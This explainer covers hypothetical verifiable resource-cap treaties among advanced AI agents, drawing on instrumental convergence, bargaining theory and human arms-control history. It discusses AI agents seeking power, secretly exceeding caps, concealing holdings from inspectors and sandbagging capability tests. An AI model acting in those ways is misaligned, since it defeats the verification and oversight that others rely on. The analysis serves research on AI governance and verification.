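# Verifiable arms-limitation agreements among advanced AI agents

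## Why competing AI agents might want to limit their resources

In a verifiable arms-limitation agreement, several AI agents would each accept a resource cap and let the others check that they stay below it. An agent here is an AI system that pursues goals over time and controls its own resources. The cap might apply to computing power, energy, raw matter or weapons. States have signed roughly similar treaties on missiles and warheads. It is an open question whether machines more capable than people could do the same with no court or government above them. The question attracts interest largely because software, unlike a government, can in principle show another party how it makes its decisions.

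The agents discussed here are hypothetical. AI agents of late 2026 partly resemble them, in that they carry out long tasks with little help, often in teams. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) reports that by early 2025 groups of AI agents were already trading million-dollar assets and recommending actions to military commanders. But the machines today's agents run on belong to people, who are bound by law, and no AI agent has yet bargained with another over a limit on its own resources.

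### How a modest goal can lead to large holdings

An agent with modest goals may still need a cap, because it can keep finding uses for more resources. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gives the example of an agent that wants to make exactly 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it can use spare resources to keep checking that there are 32 and that they meet the specification. Each check is less useful than the last, but if getting resources takes almost no effort and the agent has no better use for them, it has no reason to stop. Another of his agents cares only about one small region of space. It still gains from gathering matter elsewhere, because it can turn that matter into computers that plan for the region and into stronger defences around it. *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, a web page that accompanies the book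 *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes an AI system that wants one car to be red and could use any amount of energy to check its colour and keep away anyone with blue paint.

Instrumental convergence is the claim that some things, including resources, are useful for almost any goal, so agents with very different goals will tend to seek them. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, David Thorstad (2026) points out that agents won't necessarily seek something just because it is useful. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about fairness and other people. The usefulness of resources also doesn't determine how much of them an agent would pursue. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Christian Tarsney (2025) tried to state the claim precisely. He finds some truth in it,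 but shows that one often cannot rank an agent's options by how much power they give without knowing something about its final goals. He thinks the claim is more predictive for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power.

Bostrom acknowledged that his argument for unlimited resource acquisition mainly concerns a single superintelligence without serious rivals. Agents that face others of similar strength may not find expansion worthwhile, and he conceded that rivalry complicates the reasoning in ways nobody yet fully understands. The paperclip argument is therefore weakest when there are rival agents that could sign a treaty. However, rivalry gives agents a different reason to accumulate resources, even if their goals are not unusual.

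### The security dilemma

The political scientist Robert Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, described how a state that arms for its own safety often makes other states less safe, whatever it intends. Bars on windows protect a home without threatening anyone else, but a navy large enough to protect British shipping was also large enough to raid other countries' coasts. States also seek control of land and supplies beyond their borders because no higher authority guarantees them access, and they must then defend what they gain. Jervis quotes the British statesman Arthur Balfour, who complained that the "gateways of India" the army had to defend were further from India every time he discussed them.

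Two AI agents could keep expanding in response to each other for a long time, even if neither wants anything the other owns. Agent A, which wants only to keep its data centres running, might double its computing power to spot intruders sooner. The new machines would be just as useful for planning an intrusion. Agent B may not know what A wants them for, and even if it does, it cannot be sure that A will want the same thing next year. So B expands too, and A then faces a stronger agent than it had prepared for.

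According to Jervis, the severity of the security dilemma depends mostly on how much a state would suffer if it trusted the other side and was wrong. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain was protected by the sea and could wait until an aggressor had shown its intentions, while Austria, with strong powers on every side, could not. An AI agent with copies of itself in many distant places would be closer to Britain's position. An agent that a rival could disable in a single attack would be worse off than Austria ever was, because states are hard to destroy.

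There is a little evidence of upward spirals among present AI systems. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* describes GovSim, a benchmark on which researchers tested 15 language models in shared fishing, grazing and pollution scenarios. When one agent starts to over-exploit a common resource, others often raise their own extraction in response. This is a cascade of over-use, though, and the agents face no threat of attack. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) compares several powerful AI systems to states in a security dilemma, where a single aggressive party can draw everyone into conflict. It offers this only as a conjecture and leaves the formal analysis to future work.

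### Why not simply agree to stop?

Energy that an agent spends accumulating and guarding resources for protection can't go into anything else it values, and fighting would destroy some of what both sides hold. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios*, an essay on AI systems with no authority over them, describes arms races, monitoring and other preparations for hostility as a continuous drain that enforceable promises would remove. Very capable agents would notice these losses and so would have a reason to make a deal.

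James Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked the same thing about states, and his answer is the starting point for most later work. Imagine two parties who must divide $100. They can agree on a split, or each can pay $20 to fight, with an even chance of winning the whole sum. Fighting is then worth 0.5 × 100 − 20 = $30 to each. Any split that gives both more than $30 is better for both than a fight, and there are plenty of those, from $31–$69 to $69–$31. In general, if A would win with probability *p*, and the costs of fighting are *c*<sub>A</sub> and *c*<sub>B</sub> as fractions of the prize, both prefer any settlement that gives A a share between *p* − *c*<sub>A</sub> and *p* + *c*<sub>B</sub>. The costs themselves create the room for a deal. (This assumes that the parties do not enjoy gambling and that they can divide the prize finely enough.)

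This result is a problem for explaining conflict by the security dilemma alone. The dilemma explains why A's build-up frightens B, but not why A and B, who can both see where this is heading, fail to agree on one of the many bargains that would spare them the expense. Something must block these bargains, and Fearon found two convincing obstacles between rational states. *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, by Jesse Clifton of the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group concerned with conflict among AI systems, builds on Fearon's account and names three main causes of costly conflict between rational agents: private information, inability to commit, and miscoordination. Clifton argues informally that the full version of the list covers all but a few implausible cases.

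Two sides may fight because each has private information about its own strength or resolve. If both parties to the $100 dispute feel certain of victory, each values a fight at $80, and no split can give both that much. Talking may not help, because each has a reason to exaggerate. Fearon's example is the 1904 war between Russia and Japan. Russian leaders were almost sure they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff put his side's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. The Russians had no reason to believe Japan if it said its army was good, and explaining how it planned to win would have made winning less likely. An AI agent that opened its systems to a rival would run the same risk, since information that proves a claim may also help the other side attack. This problem is known as the transparency–security trade-off.

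A commitment problem can arise even when both sides have full information. Fearon describes two gunslingers who would each rather live in peace than fight a duel, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither should believe the other's promise of peace. A large advantage from striking first undermines any bargain in the same way. Suppose that in the $100 dispute whoever attacks first has a 75% chance of winning. A surprise attack is then worth $55 to either side, and no division of $100 can give both sides that much. An even split would still leave both better off than open war, but neither could rely on the other to honor it. Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages between states have often been this extreme. He thinks they more commonly narrow the range of workable deals and make other causes of war more dangerous.

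A commitment problem also arises when power shifts over time. A party whose power is growing cannot credibly promise to keep its demands modest, so a declining rival may prefer to fight early. The problem is worse when the parties are negotiating over a source of power. In 1939 Finland refused to give up some small islands that Stalin seems to have wanted for the defence of Leningrad, in large part because the Finns expected him to use the gain to press for more. The Winter War followed. Giving up computing power or energy carries the same risk to an unusual degree, because an agent that does so also loses some of its ability to resist later demands.

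Even agents that can prove what they know and bind themselves to their promises can fail to coordinate, because there are usually many acceptable deals, which favour different parties. If two agents have each irrevocably committed to accept no less than 60 per cent of the permitted computing power, they end up fighting, although many settlements would have suited them both. A greater ability to make binding commitments does not solve this problem, and it may tempt agents to race to commit first.

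Clifton gives some reasons to hope that AI agents would handle the other two causes better than states do. They might let copies of themselves inspect one another and report only what is needed for a bargain, or jointly build a new agent whose goal is to carry out the treaty. But he notes that this could fail because early systems might be able to start a destructive conflict before they can do any of it, or might fall dangerously behind while they redesign themselves to be more transparent. The analysis also assumes that conflict harms everyone involved. A purely spiteful agent, which only wants its rival to do badly, might gain nothing from peace. Clifton considers such an agent unlikely, but even mild spite shrinks the set of deals an agent will accept.

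### A cap between two agents

A small example illustrates the commitment problem precisely. Agents A and B have agreed on a resource cap, and each must now choose whether to keep to it or exceed it without seeing the other's choice. The numbers are payoffs that measure how well each agent achieves its own goals, with A's listed first.

| | B keeps to the cap | B exceeds the cap |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps to the cap** | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
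| **A exceeds the cap** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

If B keeps to the cap, A gets 3 by exceeding it and 2 by keeping to it. If B exceeds the cap, A gets 0 by exceeding it too and −1 by keeping to it. Exceeding the cap is A's dominant strategy, because it gives A 1 more whatever B does. The same is true for B, so both agents exceed the cap and get 0, although each would have got 2 if both had kept to it.

*GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of strategic scenarios for testing current AI models, presents a treaty on autonomous weapons as a Prisoner's Dilemma, the standard model of a promise that nobody can enforce. A strict, verifiable limit preserves rough parity between two rival states, but a state that secretly breaks it gains regional dominance.

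Not every arms race has these payoffs. If the 3 were a 1, an agent would gain nothing by outgrowing a rival that had kept its word, and the game would be what Jervis, following Rousseau, calls a Stag Hunt. Each side would then do best by keeping to the cap as long as the other did, and would break it only out of fear that the other would. Agents with modest goals might be in this position, and good evidence of each other's resources could be nearly enough to sustain an agreement between them. Such evidence is not enough with the original payoffs, because A does best by cheating even when it is certain that B is complying.

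Repeating the game can help, because A then has future cooperation to lose. But as Fearon notes of his gunslingers, repetition is no protection when the first betrayal eliminates the victim.

### What an agreement would need

An inspector might examine an agent's code to learn how it will decide, its hardware to learn what that code is running on, and its holdings to learn what it could do if it changed course. Monitoring is gathering this information, and verification is judging from it whether the agent has kept its word. Programs could also read each other's code and keep to the cap only if the other program will, an option no human treaty has had.

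Any agreement needs a limit the parties can define. A cap on computing power, for example, means little until they agree on what counts as computing power and which machines belong to whom. They also need a fair chance of detecting a violation and a way to respond in time.

In the example, suppose B detects a violation with probability *d* and, when it does, immediately exceeds the cap too, leaving A with 0 instead of 3. Cheating then gives A an average payoff of 3(1 − *d*), which is less than the 2 it gets for complying if *d* is above one third. This is a surprisingly low detection probability, but it is enough only if B responds quickly. If B needs a year to respond and A can secure its advantage in a month, A keeps its 3 even if B is certain to detect the violation.

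Finally, each agent has a reason to comply only if the capped world is better for it than the uncapped one. In the table, the capped world is worth 2 to each agent and the uncapped world is worth 0. But an agent that expected to win an open race might value that race at 2.5, and then even the most thorough inspection would give it no reason to sign.

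## What human arms control shows about inspection and security

The calculations so far assume that inspection is harmless because it shows one agent only whether the other is over the cap. Human inspections have rarely revealed so little. An inspector who tours a missile factory to check that it makes no banned missiles also sees how it makes the permitted ones, and perhaps how an air force could destroy the factory.

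In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, the political scientists Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that this side effect is the main reason states seldom agree to limit their weapons. They apply Fearon's puzzle about war to arming, which they find even more puzzling because wars are rare but nearly every state arms. In 2016 the world spent about 2.2 per cent of its output on militaries.

States' failure to agree on arms limits is usually explained by fear of secret cheating. Coe and Vaynman think this explains too little. A state can't easily prove how hard it would fight, but it can prove that it isn't building tanks by letting the other side inspect. With enough access, the other side would catch any cheating at once, so the two would hardly need to trust each other. A fuller explanation has to show why states refuse to give that access.

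### How much monitoring a deal needs

In Coe and Vaynman's model, state A monitors state B, which might arm in secret. In each period they divide something worth 1, and both care somewhat less about later periods. Without a deal, B arms, and A either tolerates it or acts at some loss to itself, with anything from sanctions or counter-arming to invasion. Under a deal, B doesn't arm, and A gives it better terms in return. If A catches B cheating, the deal ends.

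The values in this table are invented, to show how the model works.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| *δ* | How much a payoff in the next period counts, compared with the same payoff now | 0.9 |
| *λ* | Chance that one period of arming succeeds | 0.1 or 0.2 |
| *τ* | Chance that A detects an attempt to arm that has not succeeded | to be found |
| *k* | What one period of arming costs B | 0.05 |
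| *W*<sub>n</sub> | B's value from conflict once it has armed | 8 |
| *V*<sub>p</sub> | What B gets if A catches it and ends the deal | 2 |
| *S* | Surplus: the total value, minus what the two sides would get if the deal ended | 1.5 |

The total value is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 and so on, which adds up to 1/(1 − *δ*) = 10. Without a deal A gets 6.5 and B gets 2, and conflict wastes the other 1.5. A will not accept less than 6.5, so the most it can offer B for complying is 3.5.

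Suppose B cheats. It pays *k*, and with probability *λ* it succeeds, at which point everyone knows that it has armed. If the attempt fails, A notices with probability *τ* and ends the deal. Otherwise the deal carries on and B can try again. A can afford a reward large enough to keep B honest if

*δ*[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)]*S* ≥ −*k* + *δλ*(*W*<sub>n</sub> − *V*<sub>p</sub>).

The left side is the surplus that B puts at risk, multiplied by the chance that cheating ends the deal, either because B succeeds or because it fails and A notices. The right side is B's temptation, which is what it would gain by arming compared with what it gets if caught, minus the cost of trying.

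When *λ* is 0.1, the right side is −0.05 + 0.9 × 0.1 × 6 = 0.49. The left side is 1.35 × (0.1 + 0.9*τ*), so *τ* must be at least 0.29. When *λ* is 0.2, the right side rises to 1.03 and *τ* must be at least 0.70. Doubling the chance that B's arming succeeds in any period therefore well over doubles the chance of catching it that A needs.

Coe and Vaynman call this minimum the transparency requirement. Sometimes A can meet it with its own spies and satellites, and they call an agreement that relies only on these a closed deal. In an open deal, B helps, for instance by admitting inspectors.

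In the model, if giving A access did B no military harm, some level of imperfect access would always make a deal possible. This holds however much B could gain by cheating, provided that arming seldom succeeds within a single period. A perfectly monitored deal leaves A no more exposed than having no deal, because A would detect a violation at once and could respond as it would have without the deal. Until then, both sides would save the cost of an arms race.

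### How much inspection a state can afford

Usually, though, access does help A. Let *W*<sub>o</sub> be the value A would get from conflict while B is open to its inspectors. A may be tempted to attack, or to build up its own forces, using what it has learned. B may be tempted to expel the inspectors and arm openly before A can do so. An open deal has to be worth at least as much to each side as its own temptation, and the two together must fit within the total value:

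1 + *δW*<sub>o</sub> − *k* + *δ*[*λW*<sub>n</sub> + (1 − *λ*)*V*<sub>c</sub>] ≤ 1/(1 − *δ*).

Here *V*<sub>c</sub> is what B gets with no deal and no inspectors, which is 2 in the example. The 1 at the start is the value of the current period, which the two sides have already divided by the time B can break the deal.

With *λ* at 0.1, the inequality becomes 3.29 + 0.9*W*<sub>o</sub> ≤ 10, so *W*<sub>o</sub> can be at most about 7.46. With *λ* at 0.2, it can be at most 6.86. A's value from conflict without access is 6.5, so the security requirement is that inspection improve A's prospects in a conflict by no more than 0.96 in the slower case and 0.36 in the faster one. A has to see more when B can arm faster, but it can safely learn less that would help it in a conflict.

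The two requirements also affect each other. The figures of 0.29 and 0.70 are correct only if access gives A no advantage. Suppose instead that inspections raise the value of conflict for A from 6.5 to 7 and lower it for B from 2 to 1.5. A will now insist on at least 7 from the deal, which leaves less to reward B with. When *λ* is 0.1, the necessary detection probability rises to 0.33 and a deal is still possible. When *λ* is 0.2, no deal is possible even if the inspectors never miss anything, because A's minimum of 7 is above the ceiling of 6.86.

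This tension is the transparency–security trade-off. It creates a commitment problem for the inspector, A, which cannot promise to forget what it has seen. B therefore has a good reason to refuse access even if it doesn't intend to cheat, and A has a good reason to worry because it can't see inside.

The severity of the trade-off depends partly on what the parties want to limit. Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on producing nuclear material with a ban on building it into bombs. The plants that produce the material are large, slow and few. Building a bomb takes little space and could happen at many military bases, where it looks like ordinary explosives testing, so inspectors would have to visit all of them. The trade-off is also more severe at an army's weapons plant than at a civilian firm's reactor, because the weapons plant has many more military secrets nearby.

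Applied to AI agents, this suggests that they could limit large data centres more easily than anything that requires them to open their code, because the code that shows what an agent plans to do may also show how to deceive or disable it. This extrapolates from a theory about states, and only B can arm in the basic model, whereas agents would be inspecting each other. In the online appendix, Coe and Vaynman extend the model to two sides that can both arm and both inspect, and find much the same results. The gains from a deal then have to outweigh both sides' temptation to cheat, so each side needs closer monitoring than it would if the other could not arm. If allowing inspection is too dangerous for either side, they can't make a deal that depends on it.

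### Ships, silos and the bare cupboard

Between the world wars, the great powers limited their large warships but failed to limit their armies and air forces. Coe and Vaynman attribute the difference to what each power could observe of the others' forces without inspections. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, and the British Admiralty was confident that it would soon hear of a new one. Spies could miss a small excess of tonnage, but nobody thought that mattered much. The Washington and London naval treaties therefore needed no inspectors, and they restrained competition in large warships until the mid-1930s.

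Soldiers and aircraft were harder to count, because conscripts could return to the ranks and factories could switch from airliners to bombers. Inspection could have dealt with this. Allied inspectors had policed German disarmament under the Treaty of Versailles, and even the French, who tended to be strict, admitted it had worked.

Britain would not accept the same treatment, because it was weaker than it looked. Its stocks of war material had fallen to what the Admiralty called a "dangerously low level", which was tolerable only while other countries did not know. Britain had promised in the Treaty of Locarno to help protect France from Germany, and inspections would have shown the French how poorly equipped it was to do so. The United States had a similar worry about what Japan might learn about American defences in the Philippines. An AI agent far below its resource cap might be as reluctant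 to admit inspectors as one above it.

In 1964 the United States proposed freezing both superpowers' missiles and bombers at existing levels, with inspectors to verify the freeze. The Soviet Union refused to admit inspectors, and American officials privately disliked the idea too, since inspectors might learn about US warheads and the devices that helped them get past defences. By 1972 both countries had reconnaissance satellites, and they signed SALT I, a broadly similar agreement without inspectors. Satellites could identify silos and submarines more reliably than they could identify the missiles themselves, so the negotiators limited silos and submarines.

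However, satellites and the balance of weapons both changed. Coe and Vaynman note in their appendix that a freeze in 1964 would have left the Soviet Union with fewer weapons than the United States, which gave Moscow a second reason to refuse. The comparison can't show how much each reason mattered.

### Iraq

After the 1991 Gulf War, the United States wanted proof that Iraq had given up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, although it planned to restart them once sanctions ended. It still obstructed the inspectors. The programmes were still inactive in 2003, when the United States invaded largely to end them.

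American intelligence could not have settled the matter alone. Iraq had hidden much of its nuclear programme before the war and most of its biological programme for years afterwards, and outsiders learned of the hidden parts only when Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected after a family dispute. A closed deal was therefore impossible.

Inspections thorough enough to satisfy the United States could have got Saddam killed, because throughout this period it was also helping his opponents try to overthrow him. Drawing on research by Gregory Koblentz, Coe and Vaynman write that the CIA penetrated the inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. Saddam's palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, so inspectors had to search them, but he also lived in them. The office that concealed the weapons programmes also ran his personal security. Nearly all the visits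 that Iraq obstructed were to sites of this kind, and recordings of Saddam's meetings show officials discussing whether the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime.

Most senior American officials did not see this and took Iraq's refusals as a sign of guilt. The trade-off had made a state without banned weapons behave like one that had them. An AI agent that turned inspectors away to protect itself could face the same suspicion.

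Coe and Vaynman go further and say that without the trade-off the two sides would have made a deal and avoided the war. This is harder to accept, since it assumes that Washington wanted Saddam gone mainly because of his weapons and would have left him in power once it was sure he had none.

### The INF Treaty

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 is their main example of inspection that both sides could accept. It abolished American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Many of these missiles sat on mobile launchers that could move at night, so satellites alone could not verify compliance.

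The United States at first demanded inspections at any time and in any place. The Soviets suspected that the Americans wanted to learn the strengths and weaknesses of Soviet weapons. American officials gradually realised that Soviet inspectors would have the same rights in the United States. The officials nicknamed the idea the "Fruit Loops" proposal, because it would have let Soviet inspectors into the factory that made the breakfast cereal. The CIA recommended no inspections at all.

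The negotiators settled on narrower inspections. One Soviet plant made both the banned SS-20 missile and the permitted SS-25, which had identical first stages but second stages of different sizes. American engineers designed an X-ray scanner for the factory gate that could measure the second stage inside its closed container and reveal little else. Both governments accepted the risk that this system might miss some violations.

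Soviet leaders had also changed their minds about what they had to lose from inspections. In 1986 the Politburo discussed inspections of conventional forces in Europe, and the head of the General Staff objected that foreigners would see how weak and disorganised Soviet divisions were. The political members outvoted him because they had come to think the generals were mostly protecting themselves from embarrassment.

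The case fits the theory, but the contrast between the two rounds of talks is less clear-cut than Coe and Vaynman suggest. They place the American demand for unlimited access in the first round, from 1980 to 1983, but the press report they cite for it dates from March 1987, late in the second round. The severity of the trade-off also depends partly on political judgement if a new leadership can decide within a few years that its secrets were never worth much. That makes the severity hard to measure independently of whether the parties reached a deal.

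### How much the theory explains

Coe and Vaynman say that the arms races in their three settings account for almost 40 per cent of all global arming in the past two centuries. They calculated this share from inflation-adjusted military spending in a standard dataset on national capabilities. The rivalries they studied were therefore expensive, but the trade-off did not necessarily cause all of that spending, and removing it would not necessarily have saved the money. They conclude more cautiously that, because a severe trade-off arose at times in all three settings, it is probably common enough to explain a substantial portion of the failures.

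The negotiating record also does not always show what governments feared. As the appendix mentions, the United States sometimes proposed inspections it would have considered unsafe for itself, because it expected the Soviet Union to refuse and look bad. Governments could have been just as insincere when they cited security as a reason to refuse inspections.

Nancy Gallagher and other scholars acknowledged that fear of spying sometimes got in the way, but they thought that divisions inside each country did more damage. Coe and Vaynman reply that the hawks in these disputes wanted more certainty that the other side would comply, and that leaders could have given them as much inspection as they wanted if inspection carried no risk. This is a good answer to people who worry about cheating, but a weaker one to those who oppose any concession to the adversary or want to hold back an agreement as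 a bargaining chip.

States may also use arms control to gain an advantage over rivals. Maurer (2018), in *The Purposes of Arms Control*, distinguishes agreements meant to promote disarmament, stability or advantage, and notes that successful ones have often served several of these aims. In the interwar naval treaties, for example, the United States and Britain held Japan to six tons of warships for every ten of their own. On this view, a state may refuse even a perfectly verifiable deal because it would rather seek an advantage.

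Coe and Vaynman argue that even a state that wants superiority should want it as cheaply as possible, and a treaty could fix the same unequal ratio of arms for less money than a race. This works only if both sides agree on who would win the race. Their model assumes they do, since everything except state B's secret arming is common knowledge. Overconfidence, which Fearon traced to private information, could still eliminate the surplus from a treaty, and inspections for hidden weapons could not restore it.

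Vaynman's later work is less strict than the model in some respects. Egel and Vaynman (2021), in *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy*, restate the trade-off but stress that governments can revise their views of how much secrecy they need. In the model, cheating that A detects always ends the deal, but Egel and Vaynman dispute that this must happen. The Soviet Union violated the 1972 treaty on missile defences by building a large radar at Krasnoyarsk, and the treaty survived. The United States went on to negotiate the INF Treaty while that violation and others were still unresolved.

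### The end of New START

The United States and Russia agreed on a level of inspection in New START, the last treaty limiting their long-range nuclear forces. According to the *New START fact sheet* (2021) from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit group, each country could deploy up to 1,550 warheads on 700 missiles and bombers, with a limit of 800 missiles and bombers including those not deployed. The treaty provided for 18 on-site inspections a year, and both countries met its limits by the February 2018 deadline.

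The inspections ended well before the limits did. The two governments halted them during the COVID-19 pandemic, and in 2022 Russia rejected American efforts to restart them. In February 2023 Russia suspended its participation, citing American support for Ukraine. According to NTI, it stopped carrying out the verification provisions but said it would stay within the limits. A commentary from the Russian International Affairs Council describes what remained as little more than a good-faith commitment.

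New START expired on 5 February 2026. Russia had offered to keep observing the limits informally, but the United States had not responded, according to *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (Liang, 2026). Washington wanted a new agreement that included China. *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (Associated Press, 2026) points out that China has far less reason to accept a cap, because it has a little over 600 warheads while the United States and Russia are each thought to have more than 5,000. The three presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but their statement contained no steps towards limits, according to *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (Arms Control Association, 2026). In December there were still no negotiations on a successor, the association's director wrote in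 *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026).

The governments' stated reasons had more to do with Ukraine and China than with what inspectors might see. This fits poorly with the strongest form of Coe and Vaynman's theory, which predicts a deal whenever inspection can be both revealing enough and safe enough, because New START had met that standard for years. Their model has only two parties, so it leaves out how a third party's growing arsenal can make an existing agreement less attractive to one of them.

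Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, argued that the main difficulty arose before inspection became an issue. Leaders were not frightened enough by the consequences of having no agreement, and each feared that the side that seemed keener to negotiate would have to make concessions elsewhere. During the Cold War, the danger became vivid to leaders only with the Cuban Missile Crisis. AI agents that could calculate the consequences of an arms race without first living through a crisis might avoid the first problem, but they would still have to worry about looking too eager.

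## What a resource cap would limit and how declared holdings could be counted

New START could limit warheads because the two governments agreed on what to count, and a better idea can't turn one warhead into two. Better algorithms, however, can get more out of the same computers. Agents A and B could agree on a cap and count every machine honestly, and a few years later one might be able to do eight times as much as the other.

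There are no detailed proposals for a cap between AI agents, but there are several for agreements about AI between states. The most specific is a draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence. The treaty would do this partly by limiting computing power.

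### Candidate measures

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) compares AI resources by how specialised they are and how much physical space they take up. High-end AI chips score well on both because they are specialised and take up considerable space. Electricity needs bulky equipment but has many other uses, while data and algorithms take up hardly any space.

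Chips can be counted because they are physical objects with serial numbers, but an agent could stay under a limit on their number and still gain computing power by replacing old chips with much faster ones. It could also use hardware that the agreement's definition of a chip leaves out. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), an earlier MIRI report, takes its definition from US export controls, which consider a chip's performance and whether its maker markets it for data centres. The report notes that the US government has already had to revise these criteria, and that gaming processors would become a serious gap if someone learned to pool them effectively. The marketing criterion could also miss chips that an agent designed for its own use, since the agent would not need to market them.

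The draft treaty therefore counts operations per second. Its unit, the H100-equivalent, is the speed of one Nvidia H100 chip, or 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. The same chip can do about twice as many operations on 8-bit numbers, so the draft multiplies the rate by the number of bits, and an agent gains nothing by reporting the 8-bit rate instead. It could still gain from more memory, or from circuits designed for one task. Scher and colleagues accept leaving memory out of the unit because they think speed matters more.

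A limit on computing speed doesn't limit how much an agent can compute over time. The draft lets anyone keep up to 16 H100-equivalents without monitoring, which would have cost about $500,000 in 2025. Those chips could perform 10<sup>22</sup> operations, the size at which monitoring of training runs starts, in about a week. They would need two years to reach 10<sup>24</sup>, above which the draft bans training. An agent could wait that long. It could also finish sooner by using many groups of 16, so the draft counts machines as one cluster if they share a site, have fast links between them or work on the same task.

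One advantage of capping energy is that its use leaves traces. Nearly all the electricity a computer uses turns into heat that has to be released, and this would also be true of a superhuman agent's computers. But an energy cap doesn't limit what an agent does with the energy. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that chips' performance per watt improves about 1.6-fold a year, which would let an agent do about four times as much computing with the same power after three years. If the cap applied to average use, the agent could also store energy for months and use it in a week.

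Matter and territory would be hard to measure on a single scale. A tonne of processors is more useful than a tonne of gravel, and a small region with ore and a power station may be more useful than a large one without them. An agent under a cap on mass could keep replacing poor material with better material, and one under a cap on territory could build more densely. The Washington Naval Treaty limited warships by tonnage. This was reasonable because battleships of the same period were much alike, but superhuman agents might find far more uses for the same tonne.

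Holdings of different kinds could all be counted in money, provided the agents trade in something they all accept. But prices change. If a dollar buys 1.3 times as much computing each year, as one estimate suggests, a fixed sum buys more than twice as much after three years. Agents could also barter, or keep their wealth in goods that the treaty undervalues.

A cap on running copies would limit how many things an agent could do at once. But one copy that runs ten times faster can do much of the work of ten, and it isn't clear whether a program holding a thousand conversations is one copy or a thousand. An agent could also merge its copies into one larger system and report only one.

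All these measures are proxies for capability, which is what the other parties care about. Scher and colleagues say they would prefer to limit the capabilities of new AI systems directly, but nobody can confidently predict what a system will be able to do before training it. The parties could test an existing agent, but it might underperform on purpose, which is called sandbagging. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, lists sandbagging among the open-ended challenges of evaluating AI models. An agent could also pass a test honestly and learn something new afterward.

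### When software improves

Software improvements are the hardest case for any cap on hardware. Suppose A and B each hold the 1,000 H100-equivalents their treaty allows, and A finds a way to do all its work with half the computation. A can now do as much as it could have done with 2,000 units and its old software. An agent's effective holdings are the hardware it would need to do what it can do now using the software it had when the treaty began. After *n* such halvings, A's effective holdings are 1,000 × 2<sup>*n*</sup> H100-equivalents.

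| Halvings | Units an inspector would count | A's effective holdings | Units that now do the work of the original 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 500 |
| 2 | 1,000 | 4,000 | 250 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 8,000 | 125 |
| 5 | 1,000 | 32,000 | 31 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 1,024,000 | 1 |

If B has found none of these improvements, three halvings give A an eight-to-one advantage under an equal cap. A has not broken any rule, and B's inspectors still count 1,000 units. To restore the balance, B would have to learn that A's software had improved, and A would then have to give up all but 125 of its units.

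Both MIRI reports use a 2024 estimate that the computation needed to train a language model to a given level falls about threefold a year. At that rate, it halves every seven or eight months, and ten halvings take a little over six years. A model that needed 10,000 H100s in 2022 would have needed about 1,000 in 2024. The draft treaty's allowance of 16 unmonitored chips would have to fall below one chip within three years to keep people from doing more with it over time. Progress can also come in jumps. By the same estimate, the transformer architecture used in most language models cut the computation needed 7.2-fold, nearly three halvings at once.

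These figures describe human researchers working on one kind of task. Superhuman agents might improve their software much faster, or might already have used up the easy gains. A gain on one task may also not help with others. Suppose A uses half its computing for planning and half for running factories, and only the planning software improves. The first halving of the computing needed for planning lets A do its old work with three quarters of its machines, which is equivalent to having a third more machines. Even if planning needed no computing at all, A's effective holdings would only double, unless it found a use for much more planning.

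The parties could lower the cap every year to offset expected improvements. But they would have to guess the rate, and an agent that improved more slowly than expected would grow weaker. They could also share their improvements, which would preserve the balance but might require each to reveal how it thinks.

An agreement could also restrict research. Scher and colleagues somewhat reluctantly propose banning work that makes general-purpose AI much cheaper to train. They think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do it, so governments could watch for violations through interviews and whistleblowers. An AI agent might do the same research on the chips it uses for everything else, and that research would be hard to distinguish from its other work.

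Baker and colleagues doubt that states could hold anyone to a fixed amount of computing or level of capability indefinitely. They suggest using verification to monitor the most advanced systems while societies prepare their defences. A hardware cap between agents might likewise provide time to prepare without permanently settling the balance of power.

### Equal caps and ratios

Suppose A holds 6,000 units of hardware and B holds 2,000. The simplest absolute cap would freeze both at their current holdings. An equal cap of 2,000 would make A scrap two thirds of its hardware, and A would probably refuse. An equal cap of 6,000 would let B triple its holdings, so it would restrain only A until B reached the cap.

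A ratio of three to one would preserve the present balance, much as the interwar naval treaties fixed the relative size of fleets. On its own, though, a ratio doesn't stop an arms race, because holdings of 60,000 and 20,000 satisfy it too. It also ties each party's limit to the other's holdings, so if an accident destroyed half of A's machines, B would have to scrap half of its own. The parties could avoid most of these problems by using the ratio only to choose two fixed ceilings.

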